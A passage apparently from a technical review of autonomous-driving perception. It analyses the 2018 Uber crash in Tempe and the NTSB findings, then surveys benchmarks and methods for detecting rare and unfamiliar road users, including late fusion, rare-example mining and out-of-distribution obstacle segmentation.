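But the lost history does not fully explain the error. The label stayed at "bicycle" from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact. At the same walking pace, Herzberg moved nearly 2 metres sideways in those 1.1 seconds, yet the timeline shows no change in the prediction that she would follow the left lane. The system apparently gave more weight to the goal it assigned to bicycles than to her measured movement, though the NTSB cautions that the prediction process involved more factors than the timeline shows.

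Even with the correct label, the software might not have predicted that the pedestrian would cross. It assigned pedestrians an explicit goal only when they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could still predict a crossing from measured speed and direction, but only if it kept detecting the person and kept the label "pedestrian". If the label had alternated between pedestrian and bicycle, the software would have lost the person's tracking history at each change.

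Beene and Levin (2019), in *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018*, reported that Uber had not programmed the car to recognise and react to jaywalkers. More precisely, the software could recognise a pedestrian but did not treat crossing away from a crosswalk as one of a pedestrian's likely goals. Uber trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, partly with motorised dummies on a closed course, so it did expect them. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers while the software was driving.

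An early press account placed the error at a later stage in the software's processing. *Uber Reportedly Knows Why Its Self-Driving Tech Didn't Prevent the Deadly Arizona* (Meyer, 2018) relayed a report by the news site The Information that the software had detected Herzberg in the car's path but decided that it "didn't need to react right away". According to the NTSB timeline, the software did not place her in the car's path for the first four seconds.

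### One second without braking

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software treated Herzberg as a stationary object and planned to pass to her right. But she was walking to the right, into the car's planned path. By 1.2 seconds before impact, the plan no longer worked and the software detected an emergency.

Uber defined an emergency as one in which avoiding a collision would require deceleration above 7 metres per second squared or jerk above 5 metres per second cubed. Jerk is the rate at which deceleration changes, so a car with a low jerk limit brakes smoothly but takes longer to reach full braking force. In an emergency, the software began what Uber called "action suppression". It held back braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path.

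If the hazard remained after that second and the car could still avoid a collision within the two limits, the software braked as hard as they allowed. If the car could not avoid a collision within those limits, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. It would not brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

Uber told investigators that it added action suppression because it was concerned about false alarms, in which the car would brake or swerve violently for a hazard that did not exist. The delay could also make the car respond late to real hazards, and Uber relied on the operator to handle those.

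However, the NTSB found that the software did not alert the operator until suppression ended, 0.2 seconds before impact. An operator who was looking elsewhere would therefore learn of the emergency too late to respond. IEEE Spectrum incorrectly reported that the alert came when suppression began.

The limits would have prevented the software from slowing the car much even without the one-second delay. If deceleration starts at zero and rises by 5 metres per second squared every second, the speed lost in 1.2 seconds is

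½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 metres per second,

or about 8 mph. The car would have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph instead of 39. Deceleration would have reached only 6 metres per second squared by then, so the limit of 7 would not have come into effect. This calculation leaves out the slight braking for the turn, which would have reduced the speed a little further.

The car itself could brake much harder. Tempe police determined that it could decelerate at an average of 0.92 *g*, or about 9 metres per second squared, on that road. At that rate, it could stop from 43 mph in about 21 metres. Based on the recorded speeds, Herzberg was about 22 metres ahead when the software recognised the emergency. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car would probably still have struck her, but at a much lower speed.

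The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing an action may be reasonable from a technical perspective, because a system under development will produce false alarms. It criticised the combination of that delay with a design that would not brake hard solely to make a crash less severe. This criticism seems right, because false alarms are a reason to check a hazard before braking, but not a reason to brake only gently once the hazard is confirmed and a crash is unavoidable.

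### The Volvo system that Uber had switched off

The XC90 came with Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber set both to switch off whenever its own software was driving. Uber and Volvo said that their radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and that the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing one system's commands over the other's.

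Volvo later simulated the crash with its own braking system switched on, in 20 versions that varied Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The system braked 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 versions, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so these results are probably optimistic.

Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of car and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. According to the NTSB, the Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The car's production system could therefore probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe. Uber had replaced it with a more ambitious system that was less capable in an emergency.

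### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph, after several software changes. The software now kept an object's past positions when it reclassified the object, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk.

Uber also shortened the action suppression delay in stages and then removed it. The car would now brake in an emergency even if braking could only reduce the force of a crash. Uber raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed. If the deceleration limit of 7 metres per second squared still applied, a car braking from 1.2 seconds before the Tempe impact would have hit Herzberg at about 23 mph, compared with about 35 mph under the old jerk limit. Volvo's emergency braking also stayed on, because Uber had moved its own radars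 to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on which system's commands should take priority.

Uber reported that removing the delay had not led to more false alarms. But the Tempe cars had driven at up to 45 mph, and a car at 25 mph needs much less distance to stop, so it can wait longer for better sensor data before braking. The result doesn't show whether the new design would have avoided false alarms at up to 45 mph.

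Uber also tested its September 2018 software on the crash. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the company found that the new version would have labelled Herzberg a pedestrian when she was about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It would have predicted that she would cross into the car's path and started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the impact. The NTSB adds in its final report that this would have prevented the crash.

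Uber ran this test itself, and the NTSB relayed the result without reporting an independent check. Uber's engineers already knew the scene and had changed the software in response to it, so the result does not establish that the software would reliably handle other people who push or carry unusual things. The new version also included changes that Uber did not describe, and the test cannot show which change made the difference.

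The test may still help to explain the original failure. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes it as a simulation of the sensor data from the crash. If Uber replayed the original recordings, the sensors had captured enough information to identify Herzberg in time, and the fault lay in the software. But the NTSB's final report describes a simulation of the circumstances, using the surroundings and Herzberg's known positions. That would be weaker evidence of what the sensors had captured that night.

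### The official cause

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed three contributing factors at Uber, which were inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against their growing complacency, and attributed them all to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

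The evidence against the operator is strong. Her phone streamed a television show throughout the trip, and while the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and up again about 1 second before. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time to avoid hitting her.

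Tempe police also drove the car towards an officer in clothing similar to the pedestrian's, under the same lighting, and the driver could see the officer from 194 metres away. The driver was travelling at 5 mph and knew what to look for, so the test shows that the lighting was adequate, but not how soon a driver would normally have noticed the pedestrian.

The NTSB found that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures and become less attentive as failures become rarer. The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. Uber had originally assigned two people to each car, but in autumn 2017 it cut this to one, who had to watch the road and record unusual events on a tablet.

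Uber had cameras facing its operators but rarely checked the recordings. In those it checked between April 2017 and February 2018, it found 18 operators breaking its phone policy, and it dismissed nine of them. Investigators found no evidence that Uber had reviewed any footage of this operator before the crash. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, Uber's self-driving division had no separate operational safety division, no safety manager and no formal safety plan.

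### How much of the crash was a failure of perception

The NTSB mentions the software's wrong labels and predictions in a separate finding, but not in its official statement of probable cause. In that finding, it criticises Uber for failing to manage the risk from known limitations of its system. This reflects the agency's view that software under development will make errors, so a developer must have other safeguards.

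The software's errors still created the emergency. The next table shows the constant deceleration the car would have needed to stop before reaching Herzberg, calculated as the square of the car's speed divided by twice its distance from her. Some of the distances are estimates from the recorded speeds.

| Seconds before impact | Distance | Deceleration needed (metres per second squared) |
|---|---|---|
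| 5.6 | 107 m | 1.8 |
| 3.9 | 74 m | 2.7 |
| 2.5 | 47 m | 4.2 |
| 1.5 | 28 m | 6.8 |
| 1.2 | 22 m | 8.4 |

At 3.9 seconds before impact, when Herzberg was already moving toward the car's lane, gentle braking would have been enough. The software would not have suppressed it, and the jerk limit would have made little difference. By 1.5 seconds, the deceleration needed was just within Uber's limit of 7 m/s², but under the jerk limit the car would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach that level. The braking restrictions therefore became critical only because the software had failed to predict the conflict earlier.

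The perception system detected Herzberg early and kept detecting her until the impact, but it repeatedly misclassified her. The wrong labels need not have led to a wrong prediction of her path. The more serious fault was in Uber's prediction rules, under which the system discarded her past movement whenever her label changed and predicted that anything labelled a bicycle would follow its lane. More training pictures of people pushing bicycles might have corrected the label, but the same rules could have failed for another object whose label kept changing.

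An attentive operator or Volvo's emergency braking could probably still have prevented the death. Uber had disabled the braking and made the operator a weaker safeguard, which supports the NTSB's emphasis on the company's safety practices. It is less clear that the operator's inattention should rank as the main cause, since the agency itself cited evidence that people monitor automation badly. In a driverless car, the obvious candidate for the main cause would have been the software's failure to predict Herzberg's path.

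## Measured accuracy on rare kinds of road user

The Tempe investigators traced one system's errors second by second, but a single crash cannot show how often detectors make such errors. Benchmarks can measure this if they score rare classes separately. The official nuScenes benchmark does not score them separately, since it has ten classes and merges all pedestrians into one.

In 2022, Peri and colleagues retrained several detectors on 18 nuScenes classes and scored each class separately. They called a class common if it had more than 50,000 annotated examples, medium if it had 5,000 to 50,000, and rare if it had fewer than 5,000. Adults and cars are common, and bicycles and construction workers are medium. The rare classes are children, strollers, police officers, emergency vehicles, debris and personal mobility devices. The largest class has 1,670 times as many examples as the smallest.

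The dataset has 208,240 boxes for adults and fewer than 5,000 for children. In a class that combined the two, a detector that missed every child would lose at most 2.3 percentage points of recall.

A follow-up by some of the same researchers shows how much accuracy differs among the kinds of pedestrian that the official benchmark merges into one class. In *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion*, Ma, Peri and colleagues (2023) tested CenterPoint, a widely used lidar detector from 2021, with both sets of classes. On the official benchmark, its AP was 88.4% for pedestrians. With separate classes, its AP was 86.3% for adults, 22.2% for construction workers, 1.8% for police officers and 0.1% for children. Its mean AP was 64.8% over the official ten classes and 39.2% over all 18.

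### Partial credit for calling a child an adult

CenterPoint may have detected most of the children but reported them as adults, which could still produce an AP of 0.1%. Peri and colleagues designed a hierarchical version of AP to help distinguish misclassified children from missed ones, and to give the partial credit they argue for. It places each class within a broader one, such as pedestrian or vehicle, and all of those within "object".

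Under the strict rule, reporting a child where there is an adult counts as a false detection. One level up, reporting a child where there is any other kind of pedestrian counts neither for nor against the detector. At the top level, the same applies to reporting a child where there is any annotated object. For CenterPoint with a camera-based filter, the AP for children was 5.3% under the strict rule, 15.2% one level up and 16.9% at the top. For strollers, it was 31.6%, 37.7% and 38.8%. Most of the gain came at the first step, so in most of the ignored reports the detector had mistaken one kind of pedestrian for another.

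However, this credit affects only the score for adults, where the report no longer counts as false. The score for children considers only reports labelled "child", so a child labelled "adult" still counts as missed at every level. CenterPoint without the filter stayed at 0.1% for children on all three levels, as would be expected whether it overlooked children or labelled them all adults.

Another experiment by Ma and colleagues, which gives better evidence, combined CenterPoint's lidar detections with the correct labelled boxes in the camera images. The method can relabel a lidar detection or lower its score, but cannot add one. Mean AP for the rare classes rose from 4.3% to 73.6%. CenterPoint must therefore have already detected something at the positions of most rare objects, and the main fault was in the labels and scores.

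The hierarchy used for partial credit groups classes by kind, so bicycles, cars and trucks are all vehicles. Labeling a truck a bicycle therefore earns the same partial credit as labeling another adult a police officer, although a bicycle and a truck differ greatly in size, speed and how easily a crash would injure the rider. A hierarchy for safety would group objects by how they move and how vulnerable they are. Even confusing a child with an adult could matter to a planner that leaves extra room around children. The score is more useful for identifying the kinds of error a detector makes than for judging safety, and Ma and colleagues describe it as a supplementary diagnostic tool.

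Peri and colleagues also argue that detecting the adult who usually pushes a stroller is not enough, because a stroller can be unattended. A stroller also usually enters the road ahead of the person pushing it, so a car that tracked only the adult would misjudge where the pair begins. This difference would hardly affect AP, because its loosest distance limit is 4 metres.

### Why lidar struggles with small rare objects

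The number of lidar points on an object falls roughly with the square of its distance. If a lidar takes readings 1.3 degrees apart vertically and 0.33 degrees apart horizontally, neighbouring points at 10 metres are about 23 centimetres apart vertically and 6 centimetres apart horizontally. A child 1.1 metres tall and 35 centimetres wide then gets about five rows of six points. At 30 metres, the spacing is three times as wide in both directions, and only about three points land on the child. That is enough to detect that something is there, but a bin or a bollard could produce the same three points.

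The lidar detectors in the nuScenes tests combined ten successive scans, which would bring the total back to about 30 points. But aligning the scans corrects only for the car's own movement, so the points from a walking child would be spread out along the child's path.

CenterPoint, a lidar detector, had an AP for adults of 87.4% within 30 metres and 57.8% beyond. For bicycles, which have thin frames and far fewer training examples, AP fell from 54.7% to 3.4% over the same ranges. According to Peri and colleagues, lidar detectors locate objects accurately but often assign high confidence scores to false detections of rare classes, which lowers the AP for those classes.

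Changes to the training improved detection of strollers but not of children. CenterPoint normally learns classes in groups of similar size and shape. When Peri and colleagues trained one shared network for all classes, the AP for strollers rose from 0.1% to 4.3%. Teaching the detector that a stroller also belongs to the broader pedestrian class raised it to 8.7%. The AP for children stayed at 0.1% and changed only when they used a camera.

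### Combining two separately trained detectors

In late fusion, each sensor has its own complete detector, and the system combines only the detectors' outputs. Ma and colleagues use CenterPoint as the lidar detector and Co-DINO as the camera detector. Co-DINO draws rectangles on the image and does not estimate distance.

The method first projects CenterPoint's three-dimensional lidar boxes onto the camera image. It then pairs each projected box with a camera rectangle if the two overlap enough, as measured by intersection over union (the area they share divided by the total area they cover). The method multiplies the score of any unpaired lidar box by 0.4 and deletes any unpaired camera rectangle.

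When the paired reports have different labels, the method keeps the lidar detector's box and takes the label and score from the camera detector. When the labels agree, it combines the scores with Bayes' rule. Suppose 10% of the candidate boxes are strollers, the camera detector gives a probability of 60% for "stroller" and the lidar detector gives 40%. If the two detectors' errors are independent, the weights are

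stroller: 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 0.1 = 2.4

anything else: 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 0.9 = 0.27

and the combined probability is 2.4 ÷ (2.4 + 0.27), or 90%. Neither detector was confident, but both gave a probability far above 10%. The assumption of independence is doubtful in some cases, since a parked car that hides half of a stroller makes it harder to recognise with either sensor. The researchers accept that it need not hold exactly.

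This design lets the camera detector learn from images that have no matching lidar data. Flat rectangles also take much less work to draw than three-dimensional boxes. COCO, a general collection of labelled photographs from 2014, covers 80 classes in 330,000 images, whereas nuScenes covers 23 classes in 144,000.

The late-fusion paper first appeared in 2023, but its 2026 revision compares the method with detectors published up to that year. The table shows mean AP in per cent on nuScenes.

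| Detector | Sensors | Common | Medium | Rare | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint (2021) | Lidar | 76.4 | 43.1 | 3.5 | 39.2 |
| CenterPoint with changed training and camera filter (2022) | Both | 77.1 | 49.0 | 9.4 | 43.6 |
| FSHNet (2025) | Lidar | 79.2 | 47.6 | 3.3 | 41.6 |
| DenseBEV (2026) | Camera | 54.9 | 33.1 | 4.7 | 29.7 |
| CCF (2026) | Both | 79.8 | 56.2 | 9.2 | 47.1 |
| FOMO-3D (2025) | Both | 79.9 | 59.6 | 27.6 | 54.6 |
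| Late fusion (2026 revision) | Both | 80.7 | 64.0 | 29.2 | 57.0 |

Newer detectors do not always score higher on rare classes. FSHNet, a lidar detector from 2025, scores no higher on them than CenterPoint did in 2021. CCF, which learns from both sensors together, scores about the same as the simple filter of 2022. The two detectors with much higher scores both learned from large numbers of images from outside nuScenes.

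Those extra images explain part of late fusion's lead. Without them, and before the researchers adjusted the scores, late fusion reached 48.1% over all classes, barely ahead of CCF's 47.1%, but it led by 16.9% to 9.2% on rare classes. The extra images then added 6.6 points on rare classes.

Score adjustment and the Bayesian step contributed the last 4.4 points over all classes. The researchers tuned both steps for each class on a validation set and report their results on the nuScenes validation set. If the two sets are the same, this gain is probably somewhat overstated.

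Among the rare classes, late fusion reached an average precision of 45.4% for strollers, 42.3% for personal mobility devices and 32.1% for children, but only 16.1% for police officers. The researchers suggest that children are difficult because, in an image, a small child nearby looks like a tall adult far away. The lidar box contains the distance and height, which could help tell them apart, but when the detectors disagree, the method uses only the camera detector's label.

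Late fusion also relies on the lidar detector to find every object first. The researchers show heavily hidden cars that Co-DINO detected but the method deleted because CenterPoint had missed them. Yang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *FOMO-3D*, criticize this reliance because lidar detectors often miss small or distant objects with few lidar points. Their system, developed at the self-driving company Waabi and the University of Toronto, can add objects that the lidar detector missed. It uses OWLv2, a camera model trained on more than 10 billion pairs of images and text, to find objects that match a written class name. A second model estimates the distance of each pixel, and the system searches along the line of sight for lidar evidence of the object's position.

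This design seems safer for an object that only the camera picks up, yet FOMO-3D scored slightly lower than late fusion on nuScenes. Mean AP is a poor way to choose between them, because adding uncertain objects also adds false detections, and it counts a false detection in the car's path the same as one on a lawn.

Late fusion also needs precisely aligned sensors. An error of one degree moves a projected box by about half a metre at 30 metres. Adding random rotation errors of this size lowered mean AP from 57.0% to 54.3%. The sensors on a test vehicle may stay better aligned than those on a car after years of driving over potholes.

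Ma and colleagues report that their main conclusions also hold on Argoverse 2, where they tested 26 classes with an even greater imbalance between them. They tested only up to 50 metres on that dataset.

### Rare objects at long range

Fifty metres is a short distance at motorway speeds, because a car braking gently from 130 km/h, at 3 metres per second squared, needs about 217 metres to stop. *Zenseact Open Dataset* (Alibeigi, Ljungbergh and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset that the Swedish software developer Zenseact built for such distances. The dataset has 100,000 annotated scenes from 14 European countries, with objects up to 245 metres away. Its lidar scans contain about 254,000 points on average, compared with 34,000 in nuScenes.

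They trained CenterPoint on the data and tested it over the full range of 0 to 250 metres. It detected cars consistently, but nearly half of the classes scored an AP below 10%. This does not mean that rarity alone caused the low scores, because distance also had a large effect on the results:

| Distance | Mean AP |
|---|---|
| 0–50 m | 33% |
| 50–100 m | 19% |
| 100–150 m | 6% |
| 150–250 m | 1% |

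The researchers acknowledge that the annotations become less accurate and complete at long range, so some of the counted errors may be errors in the labels. They tested only one lidar detector, and its design also does poorly on rare classes in nuScenes. The result is a fair measure of how difficult the task was in 2023, but a weak guide to what a current system with cameras could achieve.

A test on traffic signs in the same dataset depends less on distance, because the classifier only had to name each sign, not find it. It correctly named 93.4% of signs in the ten most common classes and 65.4% in the ten least common. The researchers had already excluded classes with fewer than ten signs in the test data, so the comparison omits the rarest signs.

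### Unusual members of a common class

Scoring each class separately cannot reveal a rare object that has no class of its own, such as a pedestrian in a Halloween costume. To find such objects without labels, Jiang, Najibi and colleagues at Waymo measure how unusual an object is by how few others have similar representations in the detector's network (*Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, 2022).

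One method first trains a detector on a small labelled set and runs it on unlabelled recordings. For each object detected, the method takes the numbers the network calculated for that part of the scene and compresses them to ten. Similar objects have similar numbers, so common objects form dense clusters and unusual ones lie in sparse regions. A second model, a normalizing flow, learns to estimate the density at each point. It stretches and bends the data to fit a standard bell curve, whose density has a known formula, then corrects for the stretching.

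Suppose each object is described by one number instead of ten, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. The model subtracts 5 and divides by 2, which turns a typical object's 5 into 0 and an odd object's 11 into 3. The bell curve has a density of 0.399 at 0 and 0.0044 at 3. Halving these densities to correct for the earlier division by 2 gives 0.199 and 0.0022. The rareness score is the negative logarithm of the density, so the typical object scores 1.6 and the odd one 6.1.

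Human annotators then label the objects with the highest scores, a stronger model labels the rest, and the researchers retrain the detector on everything. The rarest vehicles the method found in Waymo's data included flatbed trailers, a truck's loading ramp and a motorcycle underneath a trailer. It also found objects that annotators had mislabelled.

One study distinguishes rare objects from hard ones. A distant pedestrian behind a parked van may be hard to detect because lidar captures only two or three points on them, and training on more such pedestrians won't add points. An oddly shaped truck in plain view is difficult only because the detector has seldom encountered anything like it, so more examples should help. In the study's tests, choosing training examples by the detector's errors mostly produced hard examples and did not improve the detector.

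One study reports a 30.97% gain in detecting rare objects, which here means vehicles longer than 7 metres. The researchers used these as a stand-in because they had no list of truly odd vehicles. The baseline detector learned from human labels for 10% of the recordings and automatic labels for the rest, and its average precision (AP) for large vehicles was 43.6%. Adding human labels for 3% of the remaining objects, chosen mainly by rareness, raised AP to about 57.1%. The published figure is therefore apparently a relative gain, equal to about 13.5 percentage points.

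A detector trained on human labels for all the data reached 60.2%. The method roughly matched this when the researchers doubled the share of extra labels to 6%. It therefore reduces the amount of human labelling needed, but the experiment does not show that it detects rare objects better than training on a fully labelled dataset does.

A smaller test on pedestrians comes closer to the original problem. The researchers scored the 5% of pedestrians with the highest rareness scores separately.

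| Training labels | All pedestrians | Rarest 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of recordings plus 10% of other pedestrians, chosen at random | 70.5% | 3.8% |
| 10% of recordings plus 10% of other pedestrians, chosen mainly by rareness | 72.9% | 6.0% |
| All human labels | 75.7% | 11.1% |

Even with every label, AP for the rarest pedestrians was 11.1%, about a seventh of the overall figure. The 11.1% probably understates how well the detector handles people who merely look unusual, because some of those pedestrians may have been hard to detect for other reasons and a few may have been labelling errors like those among the vehicles. But the gap is too large to dismiss, and because it lies within a single class, even a benchmark that scored children and police officers separately would not reveal it.

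### What a single-frame score leaves out

All these scores treat each annotated moment as a separate test, even where the detector used several earlier scans as input. A car that approaches a wheelchair user has many chances to detect them. Suppose one detector misses each wheelchair user in a fifth of all readings, at random. A second detector finds four out of five wheelchair users in every reading and never finds the fifth. Both have a recall of 80%. Over one second of ten readings, the chance that the first detector misses a particular person every time is

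0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000001,

or one in ten million. The second detector misses one person in five, however many readings it takes. Real detectors fall between these extremes. Rare classes probably lie closer to the second case, since an unusual shape stays unusual from one reading to the next.

Detection usually improves as the car gets closer, but the car must detect a road user early enough to respond. AP doesn't capture this, because it gives the same weight to a child at 40 metres as to one at 5. Late fusion's AP for children was 37.0% within 30 metres and 1.5% beyond. For personal mobility devices, it was 48.9% within 30 metres and zero beyond. The car in the first section's example needed 28 metres to stop gently from 13 metres per second. A system that recognised children only within 30 metres would have almost no margin, unless it had already detected them as adults and predicted their paths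 correctly.

AP also does not depend on the order of errors. A detector that labels an object correctly for five readings and then wrongly for five could have the same score as one that alternates between the two labels. Alternating was much worse in Uber's software, because each change of label erased the object's tracking history. Ma and colleagues warn that detection scores do not fully reflect how a whole vehicle performs, since safety also depends on tracking, path prediction and planning.

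The benchmark does not penalise slow detectors either. Late fusion took 360 milliseconds per frame on a research graphics processor, even with both detectors running at the same time. A car at 13 metres per second travels 4.7 metres in that time. The researchers note that none of the compared methods was built for real-time use and that developers would have to optimise them for it.

A more informative test would count people instead of boxes and record how far away each person was when the system began detecting them continuously. nuScenes has too few wheelchair users for this test. It may include only 13, in which case a detector that misses one in five would still have about a 5% chance of finding them all.

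## Detecting objects that belong to no known class

A mattress that falls off a truck may have no class name or labelled examples in driving data, unlike strollers and police officers, which are rare but have a name and some examples. Developers have two main ways to deal with such an object. They can calculate how much it differs from what the network learned and raise an alarm if the difference is large, or they can detect that something occupies a space without classifying it.

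### Scoring how unfamiliar an object is

The simplest score for detecting unfamiliar objects is the confidence that a classifier already calculates. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) uses the maximum softmax probability, which is the highest confidence that softmax gives any class, and treats a low value as a sign of an unfamiliar input. This assumes that an unfamiliar object produces similar raw scores for several known classes. The assumption fails for the unicyclist in the first section's example, who gets the same 98.1% confidence as the ordinary cyclist.

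Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that also depends on how high the raw scores are:

energy = −ln(sum of *e*^(raw score) over all classes)

A higher energy indicates a less familiar input. The sum was 8,259 for the cyclist, which gives an energy of −9.02. The unicyclist's raw scores were all 8 points lower, so its energy is −1.02, and a threshold between the two energies would separate them. The maximum softmax probability is the same for both, because its logarithm equals the energy plus the highest raw score, and the cyclist's lower energy cancels out its higher top score. The result is −9.02 + 9 for the cyclist and −1.02 + 1 for the unicyclist, or −0.02 in both cases.

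The energy score can separate unfamiliar objects from familiar ones only if the unfamiliar objects produce lower raw scores overall. Ordinary training lowers the energy of the training examples but does not control the energy of anything else. Liu and colleagues tested the score outside traffic, on a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, with six collections of other images as the unfamiliar inputs. With the threshold set to accept 95% of the familiar images, the softmax score wrongly accepted 51% of the unfamiliar ones, and the energy score 33%. After they trained the network further, with a large set of unrelated images as examples of high energy, the energy score wrongly accepted 3.3%.

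### Finding obstacles on the road surface

If a detector doesn't draw a box around a mattress, it has no object to score. Researchers therefore often use a segmentation network, which assigns a class to each pixel of an image instead of drawing boxes, and calculate the score for every pixel.

*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) introduced a public benchmark for this task. Its obstacle track has 327 test photographs of roads in Switzerland and Germany, some taken at night or in snow. They contain 388 obstacles of 31 kinds, including stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps. A method has to mark every obstacle on the road, whether or not it belongs to a known class, because a car must avoid known and unknown obstacles alike and the boundary between them is often unclear. The organisers keep the correct answers private and score the results teams submit.

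They calculate average precision over pixels instead of objects. They also lower the threshold until the method marks 95% of obstacle pixels, and measure what share of the clear road it wrongly marks. In the table below, the first two rows come from the original tests and the others from a comparison by Mu, Chen and Xu (2026), in *LARAD*.

| Method | Year | Average precision | Clear road wrongly marked |
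|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 2021 test | 15.7% | 16.6% |
| Maximised entropy | 2021 test | 85.1% | 0.8% |
| PEBAL | 2022 | 5.0% | 12.7% |
| Mask2Anomaly | 2023 | 93.3% | 0.2% |
| MultiShiftSeg | 2024 or 2025 | 95.3% | 0.07% |
| OoDDINO | 2025 | 94.5% | 0.05% |
| LARAD | 2026 | 90.6% | 0.07% |

Delić, Runtas and colleagues claimed a new best result on this track in *SAFe* (September 2026). Their method estimates how common each part of an image is, using normalizing flows like those in Waymo's search for rare objects. It then averages these estimates over each object's outline so that one noisy patch does not cause a false alarm.

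The maximised-entropy method trains the network to spread its confidence evenly over the known classes when it processes objects from outside the training data, which is how the softmax score assumes the network behaves. PEBAL, which uses energy and also trains on pasted objects, did worse on this track than the plain softmax score. Yet Yan and Elger (2026) report in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* that PEBAL reached 92% on street scenes with objects pasted into them. The track's varied road surfaces may be one reason for the difference, since Chan and colleagues observed that they hurt methods that rely on statistics of the streets in their training data.

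Even 0.05% of the road can be a noticeable area. Images in the track have about 2.07 million pixels, of which 39% are clear road, so at that rate OoDDINO would wrongly mark about 400 pixels per image. These pixels could form a harmless fringe around a real obstacle or up to eight separate false obstacles of 50 pixels each, the smallest size the benchmark counts by default.

Pixel scores also give large obstacles more weight than small ones. In 2021, the maximised-entropy method missed 136 of the 388 obstacles and reported 151 false ones, even though an overlap of just over a quarter was enough to count as a match. Its F1 score, which balances missed obstacles against false ones, was 54.2% averaged over several overlap thresholds. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) gives Mask2Anomaly an F1 score of 69.8%, far below its pixel score of 93.3%.

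The track also ignores everything beside the road, including a dog or loose wheel that may be about to enter it. For this reason, *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026) scores whole images as well as the road area. The method in *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (2026) searches only the road, so it did well on road obstacles but could not find objects on sidewalks or in vegetation. Chan's team warned that its benchmark cannot be used to certify a system as fit for real roads.

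### Why most alarms would be false

Ordinary driving has far fewer obstacles than the obstacle track, which averages more than one per photograph. To build *CODA*, a collection of unusual road objects, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) searched one million recorded scenes and kept 1,057, or about 0.1%.

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 objects a car tracks is unfamiliar, and that a detector raises an alarm for 95% of unfamiliar objects and 5% of familiar ones. This is close to the best result for small photographs in the energy study. Out of a million tracked objects, 100 are unfamiliar and 999,900 are familiar. The detector raises

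100 × 0.95 = 95 correct alarms

999,900 × 0.05 = 49,995 false alarms

so the share of alarms that are right is 95 ÷ 50,090, or about 0.2%. For half of the alarms to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.0095%, or roughly one familiar object in 10,500.

Checking several video frames in a row can help. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025) argues that an unfamiliar region in one frame will probably appear in the next, so video should give more consistent results. If the detector's errors were independent and the car waited for three alarms in a row, it would catch 0.95³, or 86%, of unfamiliar objects. The false alarm rate would fall to 0.05³, or 0.0125%, and 41% of alarms would be right. The real improvement would be smaller, because a van whose odd paint pattern causes a false alarm in one frame will probably cause another in the next.

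### What a car can do with an alarm

An alarm that is nearly always false can still be useful if the response is cheap. Responding is worthwhile when

chance the alarm is right × harm avoided > chance it is false × cost of a needless response

In the example, there are 526 false alarms for every correct one, so responding to every alarm is worthwhile only if a correct response prevents at least 526 times as much harm as a needless one causes. That could be true of easing off the accelerator, but it is unlikely to be true of an emergency stop with another car close behind.

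Slowing from 13 to 10 metres per second shortens a gentle stop from 28 metres to 17. The car can also leave more space to one side, if there is room. It can do both without identifying the object, and both give the sensors time for more readings. The planner can ignore alarms for objects far from the car's path, which removes many false alarms, but those objects may still move into the path.

Asking a remote operator for help works in fewer cases. An operator who views the camera images could tell a mattress from a shadow, but if the answer takes ten seconds, a car moving at 13 metres per second travels 130 metres in that time, so it must slow down or stop before it requests help. A car that tracks 1,000 different objects an hour with a 5% false alarm rate would also make 50 needless requests, too many for one person who supervises several cars.

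Developers can also use alarms to choose recordings for later study, where a false alarm wastes only storage and an annotator's time. Delić and colleagues also group the unfamiliar objects by similarity, which could help a developer decide which new classes to add.

### Naming objects in free text

Some newer detectors accept class names as text, so a developer can add "mattress" without labelling any images of mattresses. Many are built on CLIP, a model that learned from 400 million pairs of images and captions. CLIP converts an image and a phrase into two lists of numbers, and training makes the lists similar when the phrase describes the image. To classify an object, the software compares its image with several phrases and uses softmax to convert the similarities into shares that add up to 1, so a phrase can receive a large share even if none fits.

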